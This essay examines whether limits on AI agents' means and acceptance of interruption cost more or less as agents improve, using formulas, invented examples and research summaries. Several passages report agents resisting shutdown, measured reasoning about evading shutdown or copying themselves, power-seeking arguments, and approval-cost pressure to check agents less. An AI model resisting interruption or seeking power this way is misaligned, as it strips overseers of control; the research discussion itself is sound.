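# Whether restraint costs more or less as AI agents become more capable

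## What restraint is and how its cost is measured

An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a language model, that works towards a goal over many steps. It might search the web, run code, spend money or edit files, then look at the result and choose its next step. An agent's means are whatever it uses up or acquires along the way, including time, money, tokens, tool calls, permissions and changes to its surroundings. A token is the unit of text, roughly a short word or part of one, in which developers count a model's input and output. Restraint is any trained or imposed limit on an agent's means or on its resistance to being stopped. A restrained agent sometimes achieves less than it otherwise would. Whether that loss grows or shrinks as agents become more capable is disputed, and the answer depends partly on how one measures the loss.

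### Why designers limit an agent's means

Omohundro (2008) argued that "without special precautions" a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off and would try to acquire resources with no regard for anyone's safety. Both would help it win, since a robot that is turned off wins no games and one with more computing power wins more of them. A later version of the argument, *rational agents have universal drives* (2013), adds that money would buy it chess books and tutors. The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized this as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some intermediate goals raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Alexander Turner and colleagues, in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), proved that under certain conditions the best strategy in a formal model of decision-making tends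 to keep options open and avoid shutdown, though they caution that the strategies agents actually learn are rarely optimal. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to Bostrom's inference that agents will probably pursue these goals because they are useful. Money would serve many of Thorstad's own goals, but he would not rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the law. Even if this objection is right, training that rewards only the outcome may reward an agent for acquiring resources and staying in operation, if these help with most tasks.

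Training on outcomes may make models more likely to produce worrying reasoning, such as reasoning about evading shutdown, copying themselves or hiding unwanted behaviour, but the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested 16 successive training snapshots of one open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, on the same 76 prompts, and used a separate model to judge how often the answers contained such reasoning. The rate was 25.0% after the model had learned from example answers and 38.2% after training on preferences. It peaked at 46.1% early in reinforcement learning on automatically checkable problems, then fell to 11.8% in the released model. The study covers only one small model, which gave written answers and took no actions, and two judge models agreed on only 55% of the labels near the peak. Still, the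 result counts against assuming that more training on outcomes always increases this kind of reasoning.

### Caps, penalties and acceptance of interruption

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's guidelines for how its models should behave, includes an example in its October version of a user asking an agent to book a business trip. The user wants flights from San Francisco to London for 15 to 18 March and a hotel near Canary Wharf. Before booking anything, the assistant proposes a total budget of $4,000 and a deadline of 24 hours, and asks the user to confirm. OpenAI simply wants to prevent costly misunderstandings.

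A cap, or budget, is a fixed limit on how much of a resource the agent may use. The $4,000 and the 24 hours are both caps. A cap is binding if the agent would use more without it. If the best itinerary costs $3,200, the $4,000 cap has no effect. But if the only non-stop flights would bring the total to $4,600, the agent has to book connecting flights instead.

Software outside the agent can enforce a cap by cutting the agent off, or the agent can keep to the cap itself, which requires it to know how much it has used. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) describes *Budget Tracker*, a module that shows the agent its used and remaining tool calls at every round. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five frontier agents to predict, step by step, how much more a task would consume, and to raise an alert when they were unlikely to finish. Stronger agents were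 not reliably more aware of their budgets, and the correlation between the two was only about 0.35.

A penalty is an amount subtracted from the agent's reward for each unit of means it uses. In symbols, the agent maximises

reward = task score − λ × means used,

where λ is the price of one unit. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) applies this formula to computation. At λ = 0 computation is free and every problem gets the maximum; as λ rises the system economises, starting with the easiest problems, where extra computation buys least. The difference from a cap shows in the London booking. An agent with $1,500 of its budget unspent has no reason under the cap to look for a cheaper hotel, whereas a penalty per dollar gives it one. If the means are changes to the environment, or the agent's own power to affect it, researchers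 speak of an impact penalty.

In training, caps and penalties shade into each other. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, compared eleven training objectives, most of which score a run by its success and by what it spent. Take an invented run that books the trip successfully but needs 120 tool calls under a cap of 100:

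- A hard cut-off stops the run at call 100, so the booking fails and the reward is 0.
- A gate lets the run finish and then awards 0 because it overspent.
- A stricter gate awards −1, whether or not the booking succeeded.
- A linear cost, say 0.002 per call, leaves 1 − 0.24 = 0.76. A thriftier run of 60 calls would earn 0.88.

The cut-off and both gates treat 60 calls and 99 calls alike. Lamb and colleagues also tried penalties that adjust during training, with the penalty at a given budget rising the more often the agent exceeds it.

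Accepting interruption is another kind of restraint, since it limits how an agent responds to being stopped. OpenAI requires every grant of autonomy to include a shutdown timer. When the timer runs out, the assistant must stop acting until someone confirms a new grant. OpenAI also forbids its models to pursue self-preservation or accumulate computing power as ends in themselves. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, written by Askell, Carlsmith and others at the company, likewise calls for "not undermining appropriate human mechanisms to oversee AI".

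Orseau and Armstrong (2016) pointed out in *Safely Interruptible Agents* that an agent that learns from reward can learn to avoid being shut down. In their example, a warehouse robot earns more reward for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting boxes indoors. But it rains half the time, and when it does, a human shuts the robot down and carries it inside. This gives the robot an unintended reason to stay indoors. Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, in the long run, it acts as though it will not be interrupted again, and so learns neither to prevent interruptions nor to seek them. Some standard learning methods already qualify. Q-learning does, for instance, because it values an action by the best move available afterwards, even if the operator forces a different one.

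No such proof exists for language-model agents, so researchers have to test them. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted stop requests into recorded agent sessions and gave the agent a way to verify the sender. Across 63,000 tests of seven models, the agents failed to comply in 0.8% of cases on one set of programming tasks, 1.4% on recorded developer sessions and 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks. The worst model on the command-line tasks, Qwen 3.8 27B, failed to comply in 11.7% of cases. One of the requests said that the agent had used 95% of its token budget and must stop at once, so it was both a cap and an interruption. Kimi K3 replied to a request of this kind that it needed "to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

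### Four ways to measure the cost

The cost of restraint is what an agent would achieve without a limit but does not achieve with it. The comparison has to use the same agent, because comparing it with a rival product would mix the effect of the limit with every other difference between the two.

Absolute loss is the unrestrained agent's result minus the restrained agent's. *SAVeR²* (2026), a method for safety-training reasoning models, defines the "safety tax" this way, as the drop in reasoning performance from the model before safety training. Relative loss divides the difference by the unrestrained agent's result.

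A toy problem in Orseau and Armstrong illustrates both the absolute and the relative cost of accepting interruption. Each step of delay halves a reward's value. The agent can repeat a safe move worth 0.9 forever, for a total of 1.8, or take a move worth 1 that leads to a state where the operator may force a worthless move. If the interruption takes effect at least half the time, an agent that doesn't try to avoid it collects less than 1.75. Accepting interruption therefore costs more than 0.05 in absolute terms and more than about 2.8% in relative terms.

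Much of the vocabulary comes from discussions of the alignment tax, the extra cost of making an AI system behave as intended. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a blog post by the alignment researcher Jan Leike available by January 2023, divides it into a performance tax (the aligned model does worse at something than the unaligned one), a development tax (researchers' time, computing and pay for human feedback) and a time-to-deployment tax (the wait until the model is ready). Leike guessed that InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, cost roughly 5 to 20% as much to develop as the underlying GPT-3. The wait had shrunk from about nine months to about three as OpenAI reused its data and code. Leike worries that all three taxes discourage developers from adopting alignment techniques. The cost of restraint is mostly a performance tax, although teaching an agent to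 respect a budget also takes development work.

A performance tax can be negative. According to Leike, human raters preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to GPT-3 with 175 billion, because GPT-3 had not been trained to help. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) also treats the alignment tax as partly recoverable and sometimes negative. Restraint could have a negative tax too if, for example, a token cap stopped an agent before it replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

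Leike proposes measuring a performance tax in extra compute. If the aligned model needs T% more test-time compute (the computation a finished model spends on a task) to match the unaligned model's score, the tax is T%. His examples use best-of-n, running the model n times and keeping the best answer. Always running best-of-2 is a tax of 100%, and running best-of-4 on 10% of tasks is a tax of 4 × 10% = 40%. The 40% counts all four runs, however, while the 100% counts only the one additional run. Counting only additional runs in both cases would lower the 40% to 3 × 10% = 30%.

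The measure is appealing because it expresses a loss of quality as the extra compute needed to make up for it, but it suits some kinds of restraint badly. An agent under a token cap cannot make up the loss without breaking the cap, so T measures how far the cap would have to rise. If the agent lacks a permission, extra compute may not help at all. For example, an agent without access to the travel account cannot book flights, however long it thinks.

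The fourth measure, the shadow price, is how much more the agent would achieve if a cap were raised by one unit. If V(B) is the best result the agent can reach under a cap B, the shadow price is the slope of V at B. *CLAUSE* (2025) defines it this way for a system that reasons over a knowledge graph (a network of linked facts), with separate budgets for how much of the graph it draws in, how many interaction steps it takes and how many tokens it uses. A budget that the agent does not use up has a shadow price of zero, as *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (2026) notes, because one more unit would change nothing. *The Shadow Price of Reasoning* (2026) uses the same quantity to divide a shared token budget among many questions. In the best division, every question that gets tokens gains the same amount from its last one.

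In well-behaved cases, a penalty whose λ equals a cap's shadow price leads the agent to use the same amount as it would under the cap. But the shadow price measures only the value of the next unit. In the London booking, one extra dollar probably buys nothing, while an extra $600 buys the non-stop flight.

These measures can give conflicting results for the same pair of agents. In the example below, which uses invented numbers, both agents attempt the same 100 tasks, with and without a cap of 50,000 tokens per task.

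| | Weaker agent | Stronger agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed without the cap | 40 | 90 |
| Tasks completed under the cap | 30 | 75 |
| Absolute loss | 10 tasks | 15 tasks |
| Relative loss | 25% | 17% |
| Tokens per task needed to recover the loss | 100,000 | 80,000 |
| Extra compute needed | 100% | 60% |
| Shadow price of a further 1,000 tokens per task | 0.3 tasks | 0.8 tasks |

The absolute loss and the shadow price are higher for the stronger agent than for the weaker one, while the relative loss and the extra compute are lower. This is because the stronger agent has more to lose but also makes better use of each token. Whether restraint costs more or less for the stronger agent therefore depends on which row of the table is used, and the relevant row depends on the decision. The shadow price is relevant to a developer considering a small increase in the cap, and the absolute loss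 matters to a customer who pays for completed tasks.

### What the question holds fixed

The question is how the cost of restraint changes as agents become more capable. An answer needs to specify how that cost is measured and what else changes as capability grows. Capability here means what the agent can do, and model size is a poor measure of it. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* makes this point about recent open models, many of which use only a small part of their parameters at a time, so their total and active parameter counts can differ tenfold or more.

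As agents improve, the task, the limit and the stakes can each stay fixed or change. If all three stay fixed, a better agent books the same London trip for the same traveller under the same $4,000 cap. If only the task grows, the agent might have to arrange a year of travel for a whole department on $4,000, which makes the cap much more restrictive. If the limit grows with the task, it may be no more restrictive than before. A change in stakes alone can reverse whether restraint costs more or less. Suppose a better agent loses 5 tasks in 100 because of its cap, down from 10 for its predecessor, but each task is now worth $1,000 instead of $100. The agent loses half as many tasks, but the loss per 100 tasks rises from $1,000 to $5,000.

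On one view, restraint hinders an agent less as the agent becomes more capable, because it needs fewer means to reach the same goal. A limit that hampered last year's agent will hardly affect next year's.

The other view is that restraint costs more as agents become more capable, because people give them longer and more valuable tasks, which require more resources. Fixed limits then constrain the agents more, and developers face pressure to relax them.

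## The case that restraint gets cheaper

Supporters of the view that AI agents give up less by showing restraint as they become more capable argue that a skilled agent needs fewer means. They can also argue that many tasks have a natural end, that better planners know more efficient plans, and that some limits improve performance. These arguments rest on different evidence, and some are much stronger than others.

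### Skill replaces means

The best evidence comes from studies of how much a language model should write before it answers. Many models first work through a problem in a series of written steps, called a chain of thought. Each step uses tokens, so a longer chain uses more resources.

In *When More is Less*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested four sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models, on 30 problems each from the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions. They generated 60 solutions to each problem, varying the length as much as they could. Accuracy first rose with the number of steps and then fell, peaking at 14 steps for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and at 4 steps for the 72-billion-parameter model. A six-step cap would therefore stop the smaller model well short of its most accurate length, while still leaving the larger model enough steps to reach its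 peak.

Harder problems tend to need longer chains of reasoning. Across 100 problems given to the smallest model, the correlation between difficulty and the best number of steps was 0.57. Wu and colleagues measured difficulty by how often the model failed, so a problem that is hard for a weak model can be easy for a strong one.

To find out why, they trained small models to add up lists of numbers. A model can work out 1+2+3+4+5+6+7 in six steps of one addition each, or in two steps of three additions. More steps make each step easier, but they also create more opportunities for error. Wu and colleagues express this trade-off as

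accuracy = α × [(1 − T/C) × (1 − T/(N × M))]^N,

where T is the number of additions, N the number of steps and M the most additions the model can do in one step. C is the hardest task the training prepared the model for, and α is a constant. The first bracketed factor is the chance of choosing the right next sub-problem, and the second is the chance of solving it. In this formula, doubling M halves the best number of steps. The formula has no separate term for checking or backtracking, however, and an agent may spend many of its tokens on both.

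Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, reach the same prediction by a different route. They treat a problem as a choice among N possible answers, which a model can split into a sequence of smaller choices. The error in a choice among m options grows in proportion to m^(2/d), where d is roughly the number of independent features the model uses to represent the problem. If n choices with m options each have to cover all N answers, then m^n = N, and the total error is proportional to n × m^(2/d). This is smallest when m = e^(d/2), which gives

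best number of steps = (2/d) × ln N.

A more capable model captures more of the relevant features, so d rises and the best number of steps falls. With a million possible answers, for example, a model with d = 4 does best with about seven steps, each a choice among about seven options. A model with d = 8 does best with three or four steps of about 55 options each.

Nadgir and colleagues did not test this prediction on models of different capability, though they note that it fits the results of Wu and colleagues. They also concede that their own experiments with Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-V3 do not definitively prove that a best length exists. They found no clear best length for the hardest group of problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. This gap is significant because a cap is most likely to take effect on the hardest problems.

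Gan, Hao and Liu (2026) make the broadest comparison across model families in *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* They used reinforcement learning to train eleven models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families on mathematics problems, for up to 50 steps, and recorded the length at which the answers settled. Within each family, larger models' answers settled at shorter lengths. Qwen2.5-7B also wrote steadily longer answers as the problems got harder, from primary-school arithmetic through the five levels of MATH, and three smaller models showed the same pattern. Which of five training algorithms they used made little difference to the final length.

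These results are also limited to models with at most 8 billion parameters. Gan and colleagues capped answers at 2,048 tokens for Llama and Qwen2.5 and 8,196 for Qwen3, so the models learned their preferred lengths under a limit. They also explain the trend differently, arguing that larger models are more prone to overfit to the details of a particular question and that long reasoning makes this worse. None of the three explanations is as well established as the trend itself.

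The main objection is that size is only one source of capability. In *Critical Thinking*, Lee, Rush and Vafa (2025) looked for the best reasoning length across 15 models and ten reasoning tasks. Models trained by reinforcement learning to reason step by step, such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, tended to do best with longer reasoning than models trained only to follow instructions. If progress comes from this sort of training, a more capable model may need more tokens for the same task.

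Reinforcement learning does not always lengthen answers. When Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on programming problems, its answers became shorter as its accuracy rose. This result covers only one model on one set of problems, though, and doesn't outweigh the difference that Lee and colleagues found. The evidence supports the argument when larger and smaller models of the same kind are compared, but it is much weaker for capability in general. None of these experiments tested agents that use tools over many hours.

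The saving also depends on which resource the limit covers. A model with 72 billion parameters needs roughly 48 times as much computation per token as one with 1.5 billion. If their steps are equally long, 4 steps of the larger model use about 14 times as much computation as 14 steps of the smaller one. A larger model can therefore work within a tighter cap on tokens, but not necessarily within a tighter cap on computation.

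### Many useful tasks have an end

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler questions the common picture of advanced AI as a single agent pursuing its goals in the world. He argues that AI systems come out of research and development and perform services. In an earlier talk, published by EA Global as *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), he described them as doing something that someone wants "in bounded time with bounded resources". The LessWrong forum entry *AI Services (CAIS)* contrasts such a service with an agent that pursues open-ended goals over an unlimited period.

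Drexler gives the example of a superhuman translator. It might draw on vast knowledge of the world, but its task is still to translate the document, and once it has done this well, it has little use for more time or computing power. Drexler accepts that many goals would give an agent reason to acquire resources, but he denies that all goals do. He also argues that optimizing a system strongly for one task constrains it, because this leaves less room for capabilities the task doesn't require.

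If Drexler is right, extra resources eventually stop helping on many tasks, and a more capable agent reaches that point with fewer resources. If the agent's resources are capped above that point, loosening the cap would not improve its results.

The standard objection is that an agent can never be certain it has finished. The agent booking the London trip could check the confirmation again, call the hotel, or reserve a second room in case the first falls through. Each precaution makes success slightly more likely, so an agent that cares only about success always has some reason to use more resources, however modest its goal.

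A small penalty on means answers this objection, at least in simple cases. Suppose a booking has a 4% chance of containing an error, and each check halves that chance. The first check adds 2 percentage points to the chance of success, the second 1, the third 0.5 and the fourth 0.25. If the penalty for each check equals the reward for 0.3 points of success, the agent makes three checks and stops with a 0.5% chance of error. A better agent might start with a 1% chance of error and remove nine-tenths of the remaining risk with each check. Its first check adds 0.9 points and its second only 0.09, so it stops after one, with a 0.1% chance of error. Compared with checking forever, the penalty lowers the weaker agent's chance of success by 0.5 points and the better agent's by 0.1.

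The penalty has to cover everything the agent might use. If it applies to checks but not to spare reservations, the agent may reserve spare rooms. The penalty also has to be large enough to matter relative to the value of success. A penalty that stops an agent from rechecking a hotel booking might have no effect when the task is worth a million dollars.

Some valuable assignments, such as running a company or searching for new medicines, have no obvious end. Drexler responds that systems with bounded goals can together provide a comprehensive range of services. A drug company could order one analysis, then one experiment, then the next. This may well make each system easier to restrain, but managing the whole project would still take a lot of work. Each of ten thousand experiments would need its own budget, and someone would have to decide when to stop ordering more.

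### A better planner knows cheaper plans

A more capable agent may also know a more efficient way to do the task. Suppose a program worked a thousand versions ago but now crashes, and an agent has to find the version that introduced the fault. An agent that tests the versions one by one may need almost a thousand tests. A more capable agent tests the middle version, discards the half that cannot contain the fault and repeats, which takes about ten tests. Under a cap of 20 tests, the first agent has about a 2% chance of finding the fault, while the second always finds it.

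If the better agent knows every plan the weaker one knows, and can carry out each at least as well, it can do at least as well under any cap. But it may still lose more from the cap, because the cap may rule out many of its additional plans. For example, the weaker agent might complete 40 of 100 tasks without a cap and 30 with one. The better agent has learned powerful methods that use more than the cap allows, so it completes 90 without the cap and 35 with it. It does better in both conditions, but it loses 55 tasks to the cap instead of 10.

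On a fixed set of tasks, the loss from the cap cannot keep growing, because no agent can complete more than 100% of the tasks. Once an agent completes nearly all of them without the cap, almost any further improvement must be in how many it completes under the cap, which reduces the loss. So the argument from better planning holds in the long run if the tasks stay the same. Until then, the loss could rise or fall.

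An agent that has learned a short plan also may not choose it. In one experiment, Wu and colleagues took a small model that had learned to solve problems with 24 additions in 5 to 24 steps, and rewarded it only for correct answers. It came to favour the five-step solution, which was right 96% of the time, over the 24-step solution, which was right 68% of the time. The training favoured the shorter solution because it was more accurate, and would presumably favour a longer one if that were more accurate.

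Larger models do not reliably judge how much effort a problem needs. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) found that models often extend their reasoning appropriately when an easy question becomes slightly harder, but not consistently across levels of difficulty. *BAGEN* similarly found a weak link between capability and budget awareness.

The best reply is that an agent can learn from restraint itself to choose the plan that uses fewer resources. In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, researchers trained a model to prefer shorter answers without telling it which answers were correct. The model used fewer tokens and remained relatively accurate. Only asking for brevity works less well. According to *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (2025), models prompted to be concise remain far from the best achievable balance of accuracy and length. Some of the accuracy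 lost under a token cap today is therefore probably due to poor planning, which could improve.

However, the same study found that each question has a minimum number of tokens below which the model fails. Better planning can bring an agent's token use closer to that minimum, but to succeed under a lower cap, the agent would need to become more skilled at the task itself.

### Restraint can improve performance

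The most optimistic argument is that restraint can make a model more useful overall, as training on human preferences did for InstructGPT. If so, developers would adopt it for commercial reasons, even if they cared nothing about safety.

Early evidence suggested that this trade-off improved with model size. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues (2022) found that small models got worse at many standard tests after this training, while models with 13 and 52 billion parameters held steady or improved. That result is now mostly of historical interest, because the models answered without long chains of thought and most of the training targeted helpfulness and harmlessness, which is different from using fewer means.

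*SAVeR²* still treats lost reasoning performance as a drawback of safety training, and parameter count has become a poor measure of capability. We therefore can't assume the 2022 trend holds for today's reasoning models.

Many claims of a negative tax also rest on an unfair comparison. A model trained to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests may well beat a model with neither kind of training, but this doesn't show that the refusal training helped. A fair comparison would be with a model that had the same helpfulness training but no refusal training. That model would probably do slightly better on some tasks, because it would attempt requests that the other model refuses.

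Limits on reasoning length provide more direct evidence. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) compared several answers by the same model to the same question. Across almost all models and tests, the answer with the shortest chain of reasoning was right more often than one picked at random, with average gains of 2.2 to 15.7 percentage points in mathematics. These answers were also 25 to 50% shorter. Choosing the longest chain lowered accuracy by 5.4 to 18.8 points on average.

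Lee and colleagues obtained smaller gains by predicting the best length for a new problem and discarding answers of other lengths. Accuracy rose from 94.3% to 97.0% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 96.3% to 97.5% for o3-mini.

But a long chain may result from failure rather than cause it. A model that has misunderstood a question may write more because it is stuck, and cutting it off would save tokens without producing the right answer. Choosing the shortest of several chains also requires starting several, which can use more tokens than finishing one.

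A deeper problem with relying on a negative tax is that the benefit of a cap should shrink towards zero as agents get better at judging when to stop. A cap helps only an agent that misuses its means, because an agent that always knew when to stop could stop at the same point without one. On this measure, the tax would rise with capability, but only from below zero towards zero.

Wu and colleagues offer some evidence against this. In their tests on MATH, the gap in accuracy between solutions of the best length and the longest solutions grew with model size, reaching as much as 40 percentage points for the largest model. Stopping at the right time may thus help larger models more. However, they deliberately produced solutions of very different lengths, so the gap doesn't show how often a large model would normally continue past the best length.

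Whether a cap helps also depends on how people use the model. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* compared several methods of controlling length in mathematics and programming. The accuracy of single answers peaked at an intermediate length, but the accuracy of the model's most common answer kept improving with length, even where single answers had stopped improving or got worse. A cap that helps someone who asks once could therefore hurt someone who asks many times and takes the most common answer.

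## The case that restraint gets more expensive

The arguments that restraint will cost less mostly compare a weaker and a stronger agent on the same task. Critics reply that a company with a better agent will not keep giving it the same tasks. The essay *Safety tax functions* treats the cost of safety as varying with a technology's capability, and allows for both a cost that eventually disappears and one that lasts forever. It does not settle which describes AI agents, but there are several reasons to think that their restraint will cost more as they improve.

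### Better agents get bigger assignments

*Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that people keep AI out of high-stakes work mostly because it isn't yet good enough. Once it is, companies will probably run it autonomously, on a massive scale and with much wider access, because this will be very productive.

If people give each agent the hardest work it can manage, its tasks grow with its ability, and a limit set for last year's tasks is too low for this year's. Suppose last year's agent needed 60 tool calls to book a business trip, under a cap of 100. This year's agent needs only 30 for the same trip, but the company now asks it to arrange travel for ten people attending a sales meeting, which takes 300. The agent is twice as efficient, but its task is ten times as large, so it needs five times as many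 calls and exceeds the cap. If tasks keep growing faster than efficiency, a fixed cap will eventually be too low.

The company could raise the cap to 300, which costs little more than the extra calls. Permissions are harder to extend. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* points out that each new capability needs configuring in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that prevents an agent from damaging anything outside it. For the sales meeting, someone has to decide whether the agent may see ten passports and charge ten credit cards. People have to make more such decisions as agents become able to do more.

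With the old limits, the new agent can still book single trips, so the company is no worse off than it was last year, but it loses part of the improvement. This loss is easy to overlook because employees who know that the agent can charge only one card won't ask it to arrange the meeting, and no failed task will appear in the records.

However, most people don't give agents the hardest work the agents can manage. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how long Claude Code, the company's coding agent, worked before it stopped or a user interrupted it. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of these turns rose from about 25 minutes to more than 45 minutes, while the median stayed at about 45 seconds. The longest turns did not jump in length when new models came out but grew steadily, and Anthropic concludes that its models could handle more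 autonomy than users give them.

The flat median is only weak evidence against the argument, because a better model may finish the same job sooner and many inexperienced users joined during this period. Still, the argument fits the most ambitious users much better than typical ones. Someone who keeps asking for small code changes may benefit from a more efficient model without ever reaching a limit.

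### The last gains may need the most power

Alex Turner, who helped prove the theorems on power-seeking discussed earlier, has suggested that an agent's easiest gains need little power. He means gains in attainable value, which is how well an agent could achieve its goal from its current position if it acted as well as possible. In a forum comment under the name TurnTrout, he puts this value on a scale from 0 to 1. He thinks an agent could go from 0.5 to 0.9 just by being more useful to its designers and taking basic security precautions, but going from 0.9 to 0.99 would probably involve taking power away from people.

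If Turner is right, a weak agent can improve a lot without reaching a limit on its power. A strong agent has already made the easy gains, so the limit blocks most of the remaining ones.

But diminishing returns also make those remaining gains small. Suppose an agent's value is 1 − 0.5/m, where m is the amount of means it uses. One unit gives a value of 0.5, five give 0.9 and fifty give 0.99. Capping an agent at five units when it would otherwise use fifty lowers its value by only 0.09, or about 9%. Recovering that loss would take ten times as many units. In this example, the loss from restraint is large when measured in extra means but small in absolute and relative value. The cap's shadow price is also low, because each unit between five and fifty adds an average of only 0.002, compared with 0.1 for each unit between one and five.

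The last 9 percentage points of reliability can still matter a great deal if a project has many parts. If ten parts must all succeed and each has a 90% chance, the project succeeds about 35% of the time. At 99% each, it succeeds about 90% of the time. A cap that lowers each part's chance of success by 9 percentage points therefore lowers the whole project's chance by about 55.

Turner's claim about power is less convincing for ordinary commercial tasks. To raise the chance of a correct London booking from 90% to 99%, an agent might check the spelling of the traveller's name or ask when the first meeting starts, neither of which takes power from anyone. The claim fits competitive goals better. A company might win half its market by making a better product, but to raise its share from 90% to 99%, it may have to buy its rivals or shut them out.

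Giving an agent more means also doesn't always make it more successful. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested a small open model, GPT-OSS-20B, on simulated customer-service requests for a retailer. Raising the conversation limit from 15 turns to 30 increased the model's success rate from 3.2% to 5.2%, but raising it as far as 80 brought no further improvement. The paper attributes the remaining failures to the model's reasoning. An agent that fails 95% of the time is a poor guide to one that already succeeds 90% of the time, but the result shows that more means can stop helping while an agent's success rate is still far below 90%.

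### Waiting costs a faster agent more

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that, by default, Claude Code used to ask for approval so often that users couldn't start a large task and walk away. The faster an agent works, the more it could have done in the time it spent waiting for approval.

In the invented example below, two agents run around the clock. Each job requires ten approvals, and the agent waits six minutes for each approval. Each completed job is worth $100.

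| | Slower agent | Faster agent |
|---|---|---|
| Working time per job | 9 hours | 1 hour |
| Waiting time per job | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Jobs per day without waiting | 2.7 | 24 |
| Jobs per day with waiting | 2.4 | 12 |
| Value lost per day | $27 | $1,200 |
| Relative loss | 10% | 50% |

The relative loss rises because the agent works faster but the person approving its actions doesn't. Refused permissions don't raise the relative loss. If a refusal ends one job in ten, and there is no waiting, both agents lose 10% of their output, which is $27 a day for the slower agent and $240 for the faster one.

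These figures assume that the agent does nothing while it waits. But it can switch to another job, or a company can run several copies, so waiting may delay each job without reducing the number completed. The value of each job may also fall. If agents become so common that a $100 job earns $2, the faster agent loses only $24 a day by waiting, slightly less than the slower agent lost when the job earned $100. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) predict that prices will fall in this way for work whose results are easy to measure.

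Switching between jobs doesn't save the approver any time, though. If each approval takes three minutes of attention, the slower agent's 2.4 jobs a day take a little over an hour to approve. A faster agent that fills its waiting time with other jobs could complete 24 a day, but someone would have to spend 12 hours approving its actions. The company would have to hire more people, accept the delay or check less.

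Catalini and colleagues expect this problem to get worse. In their model, more computing power and knowledge make automation cheaper, but the cost of checking the result is

checking cost = wage × time until the outcome is known ÷ the checker's experience.

Experienced people can check work faster, but they also earn more. A checker who is three times as fast and earns four times as much costs a third more per check. Catalini and colleagues call this possibility "verification cost disease". They don't estimate how common it is, and they distrust the solution of having one AI system check another, because both may miss the same errors. If automated checks work well, they remove much of the wait for human review. For example, in Claude Code's auto mode, a separate classifier reviews each action and lets the agent proceed with those it judges safe.

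### A longer task meets a limit more often

Suppose each step of a task has a 1% chance of requiring something the agent may not do. The chance that a step avoids this is 0.99, so if the steps are independent, the chance that all n steps avoid it is 0.99^n. The chance of at least one block is therefore

1 − 0.99^n.

If a rule has an independent 1% chance of interrupting an agent at each step, it has about a 10% chance of interrupting a 10-step task at least once. That chance rises to about 50% for a 69-step task and 95% for a 300-step task. If better agents get longer tasks, the same rule will interrupt a larger share of their tasks even though it is no stricter.

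According to Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, Anthropic's tests of auto mode on real traffic found that it wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. At that rate, again assuming each block is independent of the others, a 10-step task has about a 4% chance of at least one mistaken block, and a 300-step task has about a 70% chance.

The independence assumption probably makes these figures too high. An agent that needs a company's accounts for one step will often need them for the next nine. If forbidden steps come in groups of ten but still make up 1% of all steps, a new group starts only once every 1,000 steps on average, and a 300-step task has about a 26% chance of running into one. In the extreme case, where all the forbidden steps fall in 1% of tasks, the other 99% meet no block.

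Research on agents' failures is another reason for doubt. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a human would need for the task, which gives the same kind of formula as the blocked-step calculation. Ord abandoned this assumption in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after Gus Hamilton reanalysed data from METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities. For every model analysed, the risk of failing at any given point fell as the task went on. Accumulated risk grew roughly in proportion to task length raised to the power of 0.6, and this exponent changed little as models improved.

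If blocks followed the same pattern, a task 30 times as long would carry about 7.7 times the accumulated risk (30^0.6). If the chance of a block were about 10% in 10 steps, it would be about 54% in 300 steps, rather than 95%. But blocks may well behave differently from failures. A software project often ends with a payment or a release to customers, so the steps most likely to need permission may come last.

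A block also doesn't have to end the task. Sah and colleagues had two small open models act as airline and retail customer-service agents. A verifier checked each proposed action, and the agent could revise rejected actions. The agents succeeded in 21.3% of conversations with neither rejections nor errors. When the verifier rejected something but no other error occurred, they succeeded in 18.7%, about one eighth less.

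If each block reduced the chance of success by an eighth, and blocks occurred independently in 1% of steps, a 10-step task would lose about 1% of its chance of success and a 300-step task about 31%. The loss still grows with task length, but for the 300-step task it is much smaller than the 95% chance of being blocked at least once. It may be smaller still for stronger agents, which can probably find a permitted alternative more often.

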